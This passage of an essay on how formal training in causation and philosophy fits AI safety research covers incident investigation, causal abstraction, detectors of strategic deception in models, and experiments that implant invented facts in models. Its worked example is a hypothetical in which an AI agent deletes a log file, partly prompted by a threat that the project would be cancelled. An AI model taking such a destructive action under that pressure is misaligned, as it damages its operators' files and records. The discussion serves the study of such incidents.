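This second task is closer to formal work on causation than the word "interpretability" suggests. Causal abstraction is about how a system works in general, whereas investigating an incident means finding out what caused one particular event. That is the question of actual causation, on which Sander Beckers wrote his dissertation and Joseph Halpern and Icard have both published.

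Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file. Its instructions included a sentence saying to leave no temporary files behind and another warning that the project would be cancelled if any test failed. Investigators rerun the task twice, removing only the first sentence and then only the second, and the agent deletes the file both times. Neither sentence caused the deletion by the obvious test, which is whether it would have happened anyway. But when the investigators remove both sentences, the agent leaves the file alone.

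Philosophers call this overdetermination and have discussed it for decades. Theories of actual causation handle it by testing factors together, or by testing one with the other removed. Here, either method shows that both sentences mattered, whereas an investigator who only removed one sentence at a time would have concluded that neither did.

Language models add another difficulty, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. The investigators may then need to estimate the chance that an agent that deleted the file when given the warning would have left it alone without the warning. David Watson and Beckers's calculations about smoking and cancer have the same structure. An AI company can rerun the agent thousands of times, but it can't observe the same run both with and without the warning unless it controls every source of randomness.

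Here, formal training could plausibly help with work that a laboratory urgently wants done, even without a complete map of the network. That doesn't mean Anthropic is looking for specialists in actual causation, since a good engineer could discover the problem with the two sentences by trial and error.

According to Lindsey's update, the team also plans some longer-term basic research on model cognition and generalisation, including new ways to describe cognition "at different levels of abstraction". The phrase resembles the language of causal abstraction, but describing a model at a high level is a much looser aim than proving that an algorithm matches it under intervention.

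### What an applicant can infer

A team's priorities show what work it wants done, and therefore which experience would be easiest to explain to it in an application. Someone who has built a monitor and measured how often it fails on a large model has already done the kind of work these teams now want, while someone who has proved a theorem about alignment maps would have to explain how it helps. Current job adverts are a better guide than a research agenda to which degrees a team requires.

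Neither Aryaman Arora, in advice to prospective students, nor Goodfire, in its description of its team, mentions logic or philosophy. Laboratories might still hire a logician who can also program.

Expertise in causation is more visible at Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists a Causal Incentives Working Group among the company's safety teams, separately from interpretability. A causal-inference specialist who looked only at interpretability teams could miss it.

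Philosophers' questions may also come up under other headings. In its entry on lie and deception detectors (an estimated 10 to 50 FTE), Arb Research notes that strategic deception can be hard to tell from something more like a reflex. It also asks whether a model playing a liar intends to deceive anyone, and how descriptions in terms of intentions relate to descriptions in terms of algorithms. The last question is close to the dispute over what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. People who build detectors have to answer these questions somehow, because they must decide which examples to label as lies before they can train a detector.

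Some researchers train models on documents that contain an invented fact, then test how deeply the models believe it. A model might repeat the fact when asked directly but ignore it when planning, or give it up at the first objection. Deciding which of these patterns counts as belief is partly a philosophical question. But the people who have made progress on it made that progress by running the experiments, and a philosopher would probably need to do the same or find a collaborator who could.

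Any such post will attract plenty of competition. Stanford's spring 2026 interpretability course, which Icard helped to teach, received at least 200 applications, between 7 and 20 times the number of FTE that Arb Research assigns to causal abstraction. A single university course can introduce more people to causal abstraction in a year than the field employs. But most of the applicants probably wanted to learn about the subject rather than make a career of it, and many were probably computer scientists, so the number of applications doesn't show how many logicians are looking for jobs.

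The course also narrows the advantage of formal training. Geiger covers the main methods in a single lecture, and a computer science student who follows it can run and interpret an interchange intervention without having studied the axioms behind it. Logicians and philosophers then keep their advantage in the cases the standard method doesn't cover, such as a perfect score from a contrived map or an incident with two sufficient causes.

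The course is short of mentors, so experienced people may be scarcer than beginners. If that is also true elsewhere, someone with both formal training and a record of experiments could be useful as a supervisor, even if there are not yet enough jobs for everyone they might teach.
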